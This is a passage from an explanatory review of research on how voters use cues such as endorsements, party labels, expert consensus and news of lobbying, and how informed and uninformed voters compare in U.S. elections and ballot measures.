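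The 369 subjects, all undergraduates, had a minute to choose between two answers to each problem. A right answer earned 50 cents, a wrong one lost 50 cents, and a blank cost nothing. The control group worked alone through 24 problems. In the other groups, Boudreau picked one student at random to be the endorser and showed that student the correct answer. The endorser sat behind a partition and ticked an answer, which Boudreau read aloud. The endorser was free to lie.

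In one condition, the endorser earned 50 cents for each of the other students who answered correctly, so everyone's interests matched. In all the others, the endorser earned 50 cents for each student who got the problem wrong and lost 50 cents for each who got it right. Boudreau also added either a penalty for lying or a chance that the endorser's statement would be checked. When a check caught a false statement, she charged the endorser $2 and announced the true answer. The students knew all these rules.

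The table gives the average earnings per problem. Low scorers had SAT maths scores of 450 to 620, and high scorers had 740 to 800.

| Condition facing the endorser | All students | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No endorser | $0.13 | $0.07 | $0.25 |
| Shared interests | $0.42 | $0.36 | $0.42 |
| $15 penalty for lying | $0.39 | $0.36 | $0.43 |
| $5 penalty for lying | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.19 |
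| $1 penalty for lying | $0.17 | $0.13 | $0.23 |
| 100% chance of a check | $0.39 | $0.43 | $0.42 |
| 90% chance of a check | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.27 |
| 70% chance of a check | $0.16 | $0.18 | $0.15 |
| 50% chance of a check | $0.23 | $0.26 | $0.25 |
| 30% chance of a check | $0.08 | $0.02 | $0.15 |

A student who copied a truthful endorser every time would have earned $0.50 a problem. Students came fairly close to this when the endorser shared their interests. They did about as well when the endorser wanted them to fail but faced a $15 penalty or was certain to be checked, as the model implies. Low scorers gained most. They had earned far less than high scorers when working alone, but Boudreau found no significant gap between the two groups in these three conditions.

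The $15 penalty was strong enough because, with eleven students listening, the endorser could gain at most $11 by lying. The endorser would lose $5.50 if they all answered correctly and gain $5.50 if they all answered wrongly. The cue was useless when the penalty was $5, which was less than the possible gain.

Weaker checks failed for a similar reason. If there was a 70% chance of a check and all eleven students believed the endorser, telling the truth cost the endorser $5.50. Lying cost $7.50 when caught and gained $5.50 when not, an average loss of $3.60, so the endorser did better by lying. Boudreau describes the endorser's incentives in these conditions as unclear, because the best choice also depends on what the endorser thinks the students will do. On an easy problem, for instance, an endorser facing a $1 penalty may as well tell the truth, because most of the students will get the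 answer anyway. Low scorers gained in four of the six weaker conditions, while high scorers made no significant gain in any of them.

With the 90% check, the students also seem to have been too suspicious. Always copying the announced answer would have made them right at least 90% of the time on average, even if the endorser lied at every opportunity, and earned them at least $0.40 a problem. They earned $0.25. They may have focused too much on the endorser wanting them to fail and too little on the check, which made the endorser's wishes nearly irrelevant. Voters who do the same will ignore some advice that is safe to follow.

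Some groups in the weaker conditions were small, which probably explains why a $1 penalty worked slightly better than a $5 one and a 50% check better than a 70% one. Boudreau reports no significant gap between low and high scorers under the $5 penalty, but low scorers earned $0.06 and high scorers $0.19. That condition had only 39 students, which may have been too few to detect a real gap.

Boudreau thinks her results understate how much cues can help the general public, because undergraduates have practised these problems and have less room to improve. That seems right for the conditions in which the endorser had to be honest. But her students also had an advantage over voters, because they knew for certain that the endorser had seen the answer, exactly how the endorser earned money, and how large any penalty was. Boudreau herself describes this kind of cue as fragile outside idealised conditions.

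### More than one adviser

Voters usually hear from several advisers. In other experiments, Boudreau gave students two cues at once. When one cue alone greatly improved their decisions, the other added nothing, but when neither helped much alone, the two together led to better decisions than either did separately. So a second endorsement is worth looking for when a voter doubts the first.

Competing advisers don't necessarily keep each other honest. If a yes campaign and a no campaign both know the truth and want opposite results, one of them always has a reason to lie. A voter who hears "better" from one and "worse" from the other, and can't tell which is on her side, still has only a fifty-fifty chance of choosing correctly. Boudreau's model of two competing experts implies that competition alone doesn't make both of them truthful, and her dissertation reports that students couldn't improve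 their decisions by listening to competing experts.

Boudreau's work with McCubbins is slightly more hopeful. In their *Nothing But the Truth?*, subjects acted as jurors listening to opposing expert witnesses. Contrary to the theory, the witnesses told the truth often enough to improve the jurors' decisions, evidently because some people prefer not to lie even when it pays. Still, in *Competition in the Courtroom*, they found that competing testimony alone didn't help less able subjects decide like more able ones. In both papers, adding penalties for lying or a threat of checking helped a good deal more. Ballot measure campaigns have much weaker versions of the perjury laws and cross-examination that courts use.

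### Too much information and too many advisers

Lupia and McCubbins began their book by observing that on many issues information is plentiful but the capacity to process it is scarce. The political scientist Dimitri Landa (2019), in *Information, Knowledge, and Deliberation*, argues that their model turns this problem of too much information into one of too little, since all the voter lacks is knowledge of who is expert and trustworthy. Yet people who share her goals and people who don't will both present themselves as deserving her trust. In the simplified example, she needs to estimate s and q for every would-be adviser, on every measure, with the same limited attention that made her look for advice.

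Voters' mistakes also don't reliably cancel out in a large electorate. They would if the mistakes were random, with as many voters wrongly saying yes as wrongly saying no. But Landa points out that people misread information in predictable ways that depend on their backgrounds and existing beliefs, so many voters err in the same direction.

This also complicates Lupia's practical advice, which was to circulate endorsements and make it easier to "follow the money". Landa notes that transparency helps when voters have too little information but can make matters worse when they have too much. Lupia partly anticipated this problem, writing that a message must get a voter's attention and be remembered before it can affect her choice. California's short lists of supporters and opponents seem a reasonable compromise, because they put the cue on the ballot, where voters see it as they choose, and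 leave out most of the campaign.

Landa also objects that voters who follow cues can miss useful arguments. People learn from arguments as well as from endorsements. An argument can help someone see a connection between things she already believes, and she can test it against those beliefs without trusting the speaker. But people who trust a leader tend to become that leader's audience and hear only one side. For example, a nurse who generally favours taxing the rich might get her political news from her union. She finds none of its arguments for a billionaire tax quite convincing, but she never hears the argument against it that would convince her, so she concludes that she supports the tax. Landa suggests that she might have ended up with less biased knowledge without such shortcuts, though he accepts that democratic choices would suffer if there were no informative cues at all.

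How reasonable it is to follow advice depends on the measure. On abortion or the death penalty, most voters already hold the beliefs that a good argument would connect, and hearing both sides could change their vote. On a formula for budget reserves, voters have few beliefs that an argument about how often capital-gains revenue passes 10% could connect to, so a trusted endorsement is probably the better guide. Landa describes the question of when cue-taking does more good than harm as largely unexplored.

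Lupia and McCubbins returned to their model in *Democracy's Continuing Dilemma* (2019) to consider how advisers can build credibility in chaotic times. An honest expert can't prove her honesty by asserting it, since a dishonest one would make the same claim. She has to accept some burden or risk that a liar would avoid, such as publishing her calculations where her opponents can check them.

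## How uninformed voters compare with informed ones in candidate elections

Ballot measures usually come up only once, so researchers have much better records for presidential elections. The American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey, has for decades asked large samples of Americans about their views, their knowledge of politics and how they voted. These surveys allow a broader comparison of informed and uninformed voters than Lupia could make with one exit poll in one city.

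### Estimating an informed vote

In *Uninformed votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels used the ANES to test two claims made by optimists. The first was that uninformed people use cues to vote as if they were fully informed. The second was that, if they don't, their mistakes cancel out and the election result is the same as it would be with a fully informed electorate.

ANES interviewers rate how much each respondent seems to know about politics, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Bartels estimated how the relationship between people's social and demographic characteristics and their votes changed as this rating rose, using the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He then predicted how each respondent would have voted with the same characteristics and full information.

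Suppose that, among young renters with middle incomes, 55% of those rated poorly informed vote Democratic, compared with 70% of the best informed. A poorly informed renter in this group then has a 55% chance of voting Democratic, 15 points below the informed benchmark.

Bartels estimated that actual votes differ from fully informed votes by about ten percentage points on average. He later wrote in *How smart is the American voter?* that actual votes fall about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips, which implies that coin flips would differ from fully informed votes by about twenty points. Uninformed voters do much better than chance, perhaps partly because of cues, but cues don't make them vote like informed voters.

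An interviewer's impression is a fairly reliable measure of a respondent's knowledge. Its estimated reliability is 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.89 for a special battery of 27 questions.

The more serious doubt is about Bartels's assumption that two people with the same demographic characteristics would vote alike if they knew the same amount. Someone who follows politics closely may differ in temperament or values from a demographically similar person who doesn't, and those differences may explain her vote better than her knowledge does.

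### People who learn during a campaign

One way to avoid this problem is to follow the same people over time, as Sekhon did in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*. Using repeated surveys, he matched voters whose level of information changed during a campaign with voters who were similar at the start but whose level stayed the same, and compared their votes.

In September, informed and uninformed voters in the United States differed in how they intended to vote, but Sekhon found no significant difference between them by election day. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference lasted until election day. He argues that established democracies have parties, interest groups and opinion polls that supply cues, and that a campaign gives inattentive people time to pick them up.

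Sekhon's finding doesn't necessarily contradict Bartels's, because the two estimates measure different things. Sekhon measured the effect of learning more over one campaign, which is a much smaller change than going from the bottom of the information scale to the top. The matched sample may also have been too small for a real gap to reach statistical significance.

Sekhon thinks that public opinion in established democracies is often mistaken and that informed and uninformed people share the mistakes, so he doesn't claim that American voters choose well. He also doubts that anyone can estimate who would have won if everybody had been well informed, because candidates, advertisers and the news media would have behaved differently.

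### "Correct voting"

*Voting Correctly* (Lau and Redlawsk, 1997) tested whether people would vote the same way if they knew more. Participants in a mock presidential primary voted after learning only some of the available information. The researchers then gave each person complete information about two of the candidates and asked whether they would keep their choice. About two-thirds said they would, and the researchers counted those votes as correct.

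This test is appealing because voters judge their own votes. But it may overstate how well they vote, because people may not like to admit that a choice they just made was a mistake. It is also too slow and expensive to use outside a laboratory, so Lau and Redlawsk designed a second measure that works with ordinary survey answers. In the experiments, the two measures agreed on more than 74% of votes.

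In 2008, Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, applied the survey measure to every presidential election from 1972 to 2004. It has three ingredients:

- The voter's preferences, which cover party identification, policy views, the social groups she feels close to, the candidates' personal qualities, and the sitting president's performance.
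- The importance of each preference to her, as a weight from 0 to 1. Since the ANES rarely asks about this directly, the researchers inferred it from whether she was willing to say where the candidates stood. Party identification always has a weight of 1.
- The candidates' real positions, which the researchers took to be the average perception among respondents who scored above the median on political knowledge.

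For example, suppose a weak Republican wants more spending on health care, and only the Democratic candidate favours it. Her party adds 0.67 to the Republican candidate's score and subtracts 0.67 from the Democrat's. If health care has a weight of 0.8, it adds 0.8 to the Democrat's score and subtracts 0.8 from the Republican's. The Democrat scores 0.13 and the Republican −0.13, so a vote for the Democrat is correct.

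On average, 75.1% of voters chose correctly, in line with Lau and Redlawsk's 1997 estimates. The figure ranged from under 51% in 1980 to just over 85% in 2004. A coin flip would be correct half the time in a two-candidate race, so 75% is halfway between chance and perfection. Bartels had also placed actual votes at that halfway point, using a quite different method.

The researchers tried four versions of the scoring, with and without the weights, and adding or averaging the results. All four gave much the same answers, but they all rely on the same account of where the candidates stood, so their agreement doesn't show that the account is right.

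Lau and colleagues then examined what makes a correct vote more likely, using 5,865 respondents from the five elections between 1988 and 2004. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of political knowledge raised the chance by 20 percentage points. Moving from no party attachment to a strong one raised it by 22 points, and seeing large policy differences between the candidates raised it by 24. A serious third candidate lowered it by about 12.

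Ballot measures also seemed to make it harder to choose the right presidential candidate. People in states with the most propositions were 11 points less likely to do so, perhaps because a long ballot divides their attention. The effect seemed largest among the most educated voters. Lau and colleagues warn that this was their only result that depended on how they measured the variables, so it is weak evidence that a ballot like California's in 2026 makes people vote worse for president.

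### The mock election of 2001

Surveys can show that a voter had a cue available, but not whether she used it. For their 2001 article *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, Lau and Redlawsk therefore watched people gather information during a mock presidential campaign.

Participants watched headings scroll down a computer screen, each naming a candidate and a kind of information. Clicking on a heading opened the item, but other headings kept scrolling past while the participant read, so learning one thing meant missing others, as in a real campaign. The computer recorded what each person opened, so the researchers could see which shortcuts people were looking for.

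The study covered five heuristics: a candidate's party, ideology, endorsements from groups, poll standings, and appearance. Almost everyone used some of them at some point, and people used them more when the choice was complicated.

Lau and Redlawsk found that heuristics generally made politically sophisticated people more likely to vote correctly and unsophisticated people less likely to. Optimists had hoped for the opposite, that heuristics would help the people who most needed a substitute for knowledge. The result also differs from Boudreau's experiments with maths problems, in which low scorers gained most from a trustworthy endorser. But Lau and Redlawsk's participants, unlike Boudreau's students, had to work out what an endorsement or a party label implied about a candidate they had never heard of.

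When a candidate's positions didn't fit the stereotype of his party, relying on heuristics could lead even sophisticated voters to the wrong candidate, because they expected him to fit it.

Participants in the experiment chose which items to open. A novice who clicked on a candidate's photograph may have been less interested than one who read about his policies, and voted badly for that reason. Assigning the cues at random would have been a stronger test.

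### Does a cue need background knowledge?

The obvious explanation for the 2001 result is that people need some knowledge to use a cue, as the doubters argue. The candidate's appearance shows why this might matter. Samuel Popkin, one of the optimists, argued that Mexican American voters had good reason to be suspicious of President Gerald Ford in 1976 after he tried to eat a tamale without removing the husk. Bartels wrote that he had "no idea, and neither does Popkin" whether those voters would have been right to infer that Ford was less sensitive to their concerns than Ronald Reagan, his rival for the Republican nomination.

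Lau and colleagues found in their survey data that political knowledge raised the chance of a correct vote from 27% to 62% among strong partisans, but made almost no difference among people with no party attachment. If cues replaced knowledge, we would expect the opposite pattern, with knowledge mattering less to people who have a strong cue. The direction of this result is more believable than the numbers, because it is hard to see why a strong partisan who knows nothing would do so much worse than a coin flip.

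In a 2013 working paper, *A Tool for All People, but Not All Occasions*, Bower-Bir and D'Amico disputed it, arguing that voting for your own party's candidate is so simple that nobody can do it more skilfully than anyone else. They also objected that the strength of someone's party attachment shows only that the cue was available. Their measure of party-cue use therefore gave a high score to strong partisans who had voted for their party, a lower score to weaker partisans who had done so, and zero to everyone who had voted against their party.

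With this measure, they found no sign that knowledge made cues more useful in the elections from 1996 to 2008. Using the party cue raised the chance of a correct vote by about 40 points for both the least and the most knowledgeable voters. Preferring one candidate's personal qualities raised it by about 20 points, regardless of knowledge.

Their measure is also flawed, because it is partly circular. Party identification always counts at full weight towards which candidate is "correct", so a strong partisan who votes for her party will usually have voted correctly almost by definition. That leaves little room for knowledge to make a difference.

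The two findings may be compatible. Suppose that strong partisans who know little are more likely than better-informed ones to vote for the other party, perhaps because they like its candidate's manner. Lau and colleagues would count them as having the party cue and still voting incorrectly, while Bower-Bir and D'Amico would count them as not having used the cue. Knowledge would then help people stick with the right cue, but make little difference among those who do.

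Bower-Bir and D'Amico also found that more sophisticated voters were more likely to rely on party, while less sophisticated voters were more likely to rely on the candidate's image, which was only about half as useful. They accept that voters need some minimum of knowledge to use a heuristic. That minimum is low for a presidential race, because ballots usually print the candidates' parties. It is higher for a ballot measure, since a voter has to find out who is on each side and what they want.

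### Whether mistakes cancel out

Even if many voters choose wrongly, the election result could still be right. Suppose that 40% of voters are informed and prefer candidate A by 55 to 45, and the other 60% know nothing and vote at random. The uninformed split evenly, giving each candidate 30% of the total vote. The informed give A another 22% and B another 18%, so A still wins by 52 to 48. A's lead is four points, compared with ten among informed voters.

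But mistakes often lean in one direction, as Landa argued. If only 46% of the uninformed vote for A, perhaps because B's name is more familiar, A gets 27.6% of all votes from them and 49.6% overall, and loses. A small shared leaning among uninformed voters can therefore outweigh a larger one among informed voters.

Bartels found that voters' mistakes partly cancel out. The individual gap averaged about ten points, while incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Five points is enough to decide many presidential elections. Bartels also cited a study suggesting that George W. Bush won in 2000 because he could afford more television advertising in the battleground states in the closing weeks. Such advertising would push many poorly informed people in the same direction, so their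 mistakes would add up.

However, heavy campaigning also informs people. Lau and colleagues found that voters in the states where presidential candidates campaigned hardest were about 12 points more likely to vote correctly than voters in the states the candidates ignored. A campaign probably helps most when both sides can afford to reach voters.

Lau and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if everyone had voted correctly between 1980 and 2004. On average, Democratic candidates would have gained about 6 points and Republicans would have lost about 8, with most of the rest going to third-party candidates. This implies that ignorance helped Republicans a lot, whereas Bartels's estimates imply that it helped Democrats slightly. The two studies cover different periods but share four elections, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

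Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different benchmarks. Bartels asked how better-informed people with similar characteristics voted, while Lau and colleagues asked which candidate fitted the voter's own stated views. If informed people of a given age and income are more Republican than the policy answers of similar but less-informed people would suggest, the two methods will classify different votes as mistakes. The evidence that mistakes don't cancel out is therefore stronger than the evidence about which party they help.

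### Whether the informed know best

Bartels's method uses informed voters as a guide to what uninformed voters would want if they were better informed. This is doubtful if following politics changes people's loyalties as well as their knowledge. Another reason for caution is that informed voters on Proposition 7 were no better than others at voting in line with their own preferences.

The correct voting measure avoids part of this problem because it starts from the voter's own values. But it still relies on the more knowledgeable half of survey respondents to judge where the candidates stand and how honest or competent they are. If those respondents share a mistaken belief about a candidate, the measure will count votes based on that belief as correct.

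It also takes the voter's stated views as given, which matters more as the parties move apart. Bower-Bir and D'Amico report that the party cue raised the chance of a correct vote by about 20 points when the candidates were ideologically close and by about 40 when they were far apart. (The regression table in their working paper shows the opposite sign for this effect, possibly a misprint.) Lau and colleagues also found more correct voting when the candidates were more distinct, and their highest figure was for 2004, one of the elections they classed that way.

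Polarisation can make the party label a better guide, because when nearly all Democratic candidates support a policy and nearly all Republicans oppose it, voters can infer a candidate's position from the label alone. But polarisation might also raise the score without improving anyone's choice. A voter who adopts her party's position on health care and then votes for her party will look correct, whether or not the policy is good for her.

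A high score for correct voting also doesn't mean that voters are well represented. Lau and colleagues compare a race between two centrists with a race among four candidates spread across the ideological spectrum. More people may vote correctly in the first, but more may support someone who agrees with them in the second. In a race between two candidates at opposite extremes, a moderate can easily tell which is closer to her and vote correctly for someone she mostly disagrees with.

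## When party labels give the wrong answer

The doubters pointed out that to use a party label, voters must know which party a politician or measure belongs to and where that party stands on the question. Voters can get either one wrong.

The first step is harder on ballot measures, because a proposition has no party. California's printed lists of supporters and opponents help only if they include a party or someone whose party the voter knows. The second step is hard even with politicians. Bergan and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 20% of the public could consistently say where parties and candidates stood. Another study they cite suggests that people didn't know the candidates' positions on COVID-19 measures, even after the pandemic had dominated the news for months.

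A rough sense of left and right makes up for some of this. In the appendix to *Heuristics in Context* (2016), Fortunato and Stevenson analysed a survey of what Americans knew about the parties. People who knew that Democrats are to the left of Republicans were about 30 percentage points more likely to match the correct party to a position on abortion or health care reform. On immigration and defence spending, the advantage was only about 15 points.

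Even a voter who gets both steps right will reach the wrong answer if the politician broke with the party.

### Senators who leave the party line

Suppose 100 people know their senator's party and its position on a bill, and use these to infer how the senator voted. Another 100 know neither and guess. If the senator votes with the party, everyone in the first group and about half the guessers will be right. If the senator votes against the party, about half the guessers will still be right, but everyone in the first group will be wrong.

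Dancey and Sheagley (2013), in *Heuristics Behaving Badly*, found this pattern in a large 2006 survey that tested what people knew about their senators' positions on seven high-profile votes. Politically interested people were the most likely to know a senator's position when she had voted with her party, and the most likely to get it wrong when she hadn't. They knew enough to infer her position from her party label, which misled them when she broke with the party. Less interested people could say "don't know", which leaves voters uninformed but doesn't lead them to punish a senator for a vote she never cast.

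The label is still useful to interested people. The average party-unity score in Fortunato and Stevenson's data was 0.83, where 1 means always voting with the party. At that rate, someone who applied the label every time would be right on about five votes in six, much better than guessing.

Fortunato and Stevenson argue that many voters know when to stop relying on the party label. They predicted that people would rely on it less if their senator had a record of disloyalty, and tested this with the answers of 13,369 people about 99 senators. The answers concerned seven Senate votes, on a trade agreement with Central America, an abortion ban, a capital-gains tax cut, immigration, withdrawal from Iraq, stem cell research and the minimum wage. As predicted, people were less inclined to assume a less loyal senator had followed the party. They treated newly elected senators, who had no record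 yet, as loyal.

John McCain and Jon Kyl were both Republican senators from Arizona, but McCain had a reputation as a maverick and Kyl didn't. Their constituents thought Kyl was more likely to have voted the party line, which matched the two men's records. This can't be explained by voters assuming that senators are disloyal when the other party dominates their state, because Arizona was a Republican state.

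Voters probably learn who the mavericks are from the news. Fortunato and Stevenson searched ten years of newspaper stories and broadcast transcripts for reports that mentioned a senator alongside words such as "maverick" or "buck the party". Senators who voted against their party more often attracted a larger share of such reports, and their constituents relied less on the party label.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies about politically interested people comes from whom they count. Fortunato and Stevenson's main analysis includes only people who knew their senator's party and which party was further left, since nobody else could use the label properly. Among these people, the most interested were less likely than others to apply the label to mavericks, for whom it works worst. When Fortunato and Stevenson included everyone, the most interested were more likely to apply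 it to all senators, including mavericks, as Dancey and Sheagley had concluded.

Fortunato and Stevenson's restriction makes sense for a study of how well people use a tool they already have. But a study of what happens when inattentive people start following politics has to include them. Such a person will probably learn her senator's party before she learns on which votes he went against it, and in between she is easier to mislead about those votes.

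In more recent Congresses, voters may rely on the label too little. In *Partisanship and Perceptions of Party-Line Voting in Congress*, Dancey and Sheagley (2018) found in a 2014 survey that people underestimate how often their own party's legislators vote the party line, even after reading that such voting is very common. Respondents judged the other party's unity fairly accurately.

### A test with anonymous politicians

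In Bergan and colleagues' test with unnamed members of the House of Representatives, described earlier, the party label almost never misled anyone. Each respondent judged 30 votes, cast by six members on five prominent bills from 2019 and 2020. The parties split on four of the bills, while the fifth, a pandemic relief law called the CARES Act, passed with support from both.

Respondents weren't given the politicians' names, so they couldn't rely on what they knew or felt about a particular person. Some saw only the politician's party. Others also saw gender and whether the politician was in a first term, and a third group saw all of that plus region, religion, ethnicity and military service. Once the party was known, the extra details gave almost no further information about the votes. Someone who followed the party on the four divisive bills and assumed that everyone had supported the CARES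 Act would have got all 30 judgements right.

The researchers gave the test to 72 state legislators and to 408 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

| Details in each profile | State legislators correct | Public correct |
|---|---|---|
| Party only | 95% | 62% |
| Party and two others | 91% | 59% |
| Party and six others | 80% | 60% |
| All profiles | 86% | 60% |

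The profile named the party for everyone, so the public must have had trouble with the second step, knowing how that party had voted. If people either knew the party's vote or guessed, a score of 62% would mean that they knew it in about a quarter of cases. They realised that the label mattered, rating its usefulness at 4.1 out of 5, close to the legislators' 4.4. But they also rated the irrelevant details slightly above the middle of the scale, while the legislators rated them near the bottom.

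The legislators lost 15 points as the number of irrelevant details grew. They may have been distracted, or they may have treated each detail as a small piece of evidence. Someone who did that with a Democratic veteran from the South might count two conservative-sounding details against one party label and guess that he voted with the Republicans.

The public's scores were already close to what guessing would produce, so they had little room to fall. They barely changed between the three versions, and the extra details caused a statistically significant drop only in a model that adjusted for respondents' characteristics.

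This test may exaggerate the public's weakness. The participants earned 50 cents each, and some probably answered carelessly. More educated people and stronger partisans did slightly worse than others in the statistical model, which is odd if everyone was trying. The most attentive tenth of the public got only 53% right when they saw only the party, although that figure comes from perhaps 15 people. The legislators were the 1% of those invited who agreed to take part, and they follow party politics for a living. Still, these problems don't easily explain the overall gap of 26 points between the two groups.

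The test also shows why researchers shouldn't treat less reliance on party as a sign of better judgement. Several studies have found that people rely less on party cues when they have other information, which can look like independent thinking. The legislators in Bergan and colleagues' test did the same, but they became less accurate.

### Policy information and effort

A ballot measure has no record for voters to check, and a party may back a measure that its supporters would oppose if they understood it. This resembles the case of the maverick senator, because the party's position is known but isn't what its supporters would expect.

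In an experiment described by an LSE blog (2019), researchers asked Americans about a choice between sales taxes and income taxes, and varied which side their party took. Democrats followed their party to either side, but did so less once the researchers told them that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from poorer people. For example, under an 8% sales tax, a household that earns $20,000 and spends all of it pays 8% of its income, while a household that earns $200,000 and spends half of it pays 4%. Party cues also had less influence on opinions about another policy whose ideological direction was obvious from the start.

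The Democrats in that experiment might have changed their minds because they had a new fact or because the fact made them think harder. People who know more about politics often also think about it more, so comparing well-informed and poorly informed people can't separate the two explanations. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, separated them in two large experiments with American adults. Some participants received information about the policy, and others had to think harder. Information weakened the influence of party cues, but thinking harder by itself did not.

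This makes sense if people follow their party because they lack facts. A Democrat who thinks hard about a tax change but doesn't know who pays sales taxes has little to reason with except her party's position. Urging voters to think carefully about fourteen propositions may therefore achieve less than telling them one relevant consequence of each. Participants in the tax experiment were given a fact about who would pay, which a voter can use much more easily than the formula in an official digest.

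Tappin and McKay measured how strongly people follow their party, not whether they make better choices. For the legislators in Bergan and colleagues' study, the most useful fact was the party label. Information improves a vote if it concerns the consequences the voter cares about, but a true, irrelevant detail can lead voters to rely less on a reliable cue without giving them anything better.

The effect also varied from issue to issue, according to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, a summary by an organisation that supports McKay's research.

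### When lobbyists shaped the party's position

Voters can also doubt a party's motives. In the model of advice described earlier, a cue is less useful to a voter who is less sure that the cue-giver shares her interests, and lobbying is an obvious reason for doubt. In *Partisan influence in suspicious times*, Robison (2021) tested how people react when they learn about lobbying.

In each of four experiments, American partisans read about a policy proposal with arguments on both sides. Some didn't learn where the parties stood. Others learned that their own party supported the proposal. A third set learned this too, but also read that lobbying or donations from groups that would benefit had influenced the party. The proposal in the first experiment was to privatise air traffic control, and in the other three it was to shift state taxes from sales taxes towards income taxes or the reverse.

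Across all four experiments, the party's endorsement raised support by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, but by only about 4 points when people also read about the lobbying. In the first two experiments, some people read instead that the party had consulted experts and the public, which generally made them follow the party more.

If people treated the party only as a source of information, they would worry less about lobbying when the party's position fits its usual ideology or when the lobbyists are allies. Robison found little sign that people worry less about allies. In his third experiment, with 2,460 people, he varied whether companies, labour unions or unspecified interest groups had influenced the party. Republicans trust companies more than Democrats do, yet they cut their support most, by 12 points, when companies were behind their party's position. Democrats generally like unions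 better than Republicans do, but they cut their support by about 5 points when a union was behind their party's position.

The party's usual ideology mattered somewhat more. In the three tax experiments combined, news of lobbying lowered support for the party by 3 points when its position was typical and by 6 when it was out of character. Robison focuses on the loss of support in both cases.

In the third experiment, Robison also asked people whether the tax change would improve the economy and the finances of various groups. Those who had read about the lobbying were almost as optimistic about its effects as those who hadn't, but they were less willing to support it. Robison suggests that people dislike being used by self-interested leaders and, to avoid it, will give up a policy they expect to work.

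That may be right, but his measure could have missed a relevant change in beliefs. He averaged the answers about poor, middle-class and rich people into one score, so someone who came to think the policy would help the rich at the expense of the poor could have kept the same score. The answers tended to rise and fall together, however, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

The fourth experiment, in September 2020, reused the second experiment's materials, but the endorsement raised support by 12 points without news of lobbying and by 10 points with it, which was not a significant difference. Robison thinks the presidential campaign may have made people more eager to defend their side, or that they may already have heard a lot about taxes. Most American ballot measures also go to a vote during a campaign season, but many get little attention, and he expects news of lobbying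 to matter more on less prominent issues.

Voters can also be too suspicious. After reading about interest-group donations, some of Robison's participants turned against a policy that fitted their party's record and that they still expected to do good. Interest groups donate to both parties, so opponents can raise this suspicion about many measures. If a voter already wanted the policy, learning of the donations gives her a reason to check what it would do, but not to vote against it.

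### Cues that change what a voter wants

A party cue can inform a vote or change what the voter wants. Suppose two Democrats support a switch from income taxes to sales taxes because their party does. Ann wants poorer people to pay less and assumes the plan would do that. Beth wanted the same thing until her party backed the switch, but she has since decided that economic growth matters more. If both learn that sales taxes are regressive, Ann will change her vote and Beth won't.

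The standard of a competent vote can be applied to Ann's case, because her goals stayed the same and the cue gave her a false belief about how to reach them. Beth's goals changed, so her vote is competent by her new goals and mistaken by her old ones. Her change of mind may not be bad, since a party can persuade people with good arguments. But a label alone contains no argument, and someone who changes her goals because of it has only her loyalty as a reason.

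The studies of Senate and House votes measured only people's beliefs about what politicians had done. They can show that a party label informs or misinforms people, but not whether it changes their goals.

The tax experiment on the LSE blog suggests that many Democrats were like Ann, because one fact about who pays was enough to weaken their party's influence on them. Tappin and McKay's results suggest the same, but the NOMIS Foundation's summary mentions that some people may use policy details to work out which position suits their social group. A Democrat who learns that a tax falls on the poor may be learning what people like her are supposed to think, in which case the information is just another cue.

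Robison's third experiment provides a little evidence that cues change how people see a policy. An endorsement made people see the policy as closer to their own ideology. He had recorded each person's ideology before the experiment, so the change could only have come from where they placed the policy. Their goals may also have changed, but he didn't measure them again afterwards.

The evidence on changing opinions comes closest to Beth's case. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* surveyed the same people twice and found that party cues moved them less on issues they had already considered important, particularly when the cue went against the party's usual ideology. But a new opinion about a policy may reflect a new belief about its effects rather than new goals. To detect a change like Beth's, researchers would have to ask about goals, such as how much tax poorer people should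 pay, before and after people learn their party's position.

These results suggest that the risk on ballot measures depends on the subject. Few voters care in advance where a reserve fund's capital-gains threshold should be, so their party can easily set their opinion on it. The party probably does this by telling them which vote serves a goal they already have, such as a stable budget. If the party is wrong about the threshold, they will vote against a goal they still hold.

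## Following scientific consensus on technical questions

A voter who doubts that her party understands a reserve fund's threshold can look for people who have studied it. If nearly all of them agree, she can use their agreement as a cue too. The best-known example is the 97% figure for climate scientists who accept that humans are changing the climate.

A layperson who hears a consensus cue learns that many specialists accept a claim, but not why they accept it. On climate change, she learns directly only what climate scientists believe, and infers that the claim is probably true because they know the evidence. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* describes this shortcut as attractive because it condenses complex science into one simple fact, which takes less effort to learn.

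In the simplified example of advice given earlier, a consensus is mainly evidence that q is high, meaning that the cue-givers are right about the facts. It gives little evidence about s, which is whether they want what the voter wants. It also covers only the question the specialists answered. Agreement that humans are warming the planet doesn't settle whether a particular tax on petrol is a good idea.

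### How a layperson can choose between experts

Experts on a ballot measure often disagree, or campaigns make them appear to. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could reasonably trust one of two rival experts without becoming an expert. He distinguished "esoteric" claims, which only specialists can check, from "exoteric" claims, which anyone can check. If two economists disagree about a carbon tax, a claim about flaws in a forecasting model is esoteric to most voters, while a claim that an oil company pays one of the economists is exoteric.

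Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, their credentials, their interests, their track records, and how many other experts agree with each.

A voter usually can't judge experts' arguments, but she can watch them debate. If one economist answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. This is weak evidence, because a trained debater can look well informed without being so. Credentials show that other experts vouch for someone's competence, so their reliability depends on who awards them.

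Interests are often the easiest thing to find out. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company-funded researchers needn't have lied, since an interest can also bias a sincere person's judgement or affect which studies get published.

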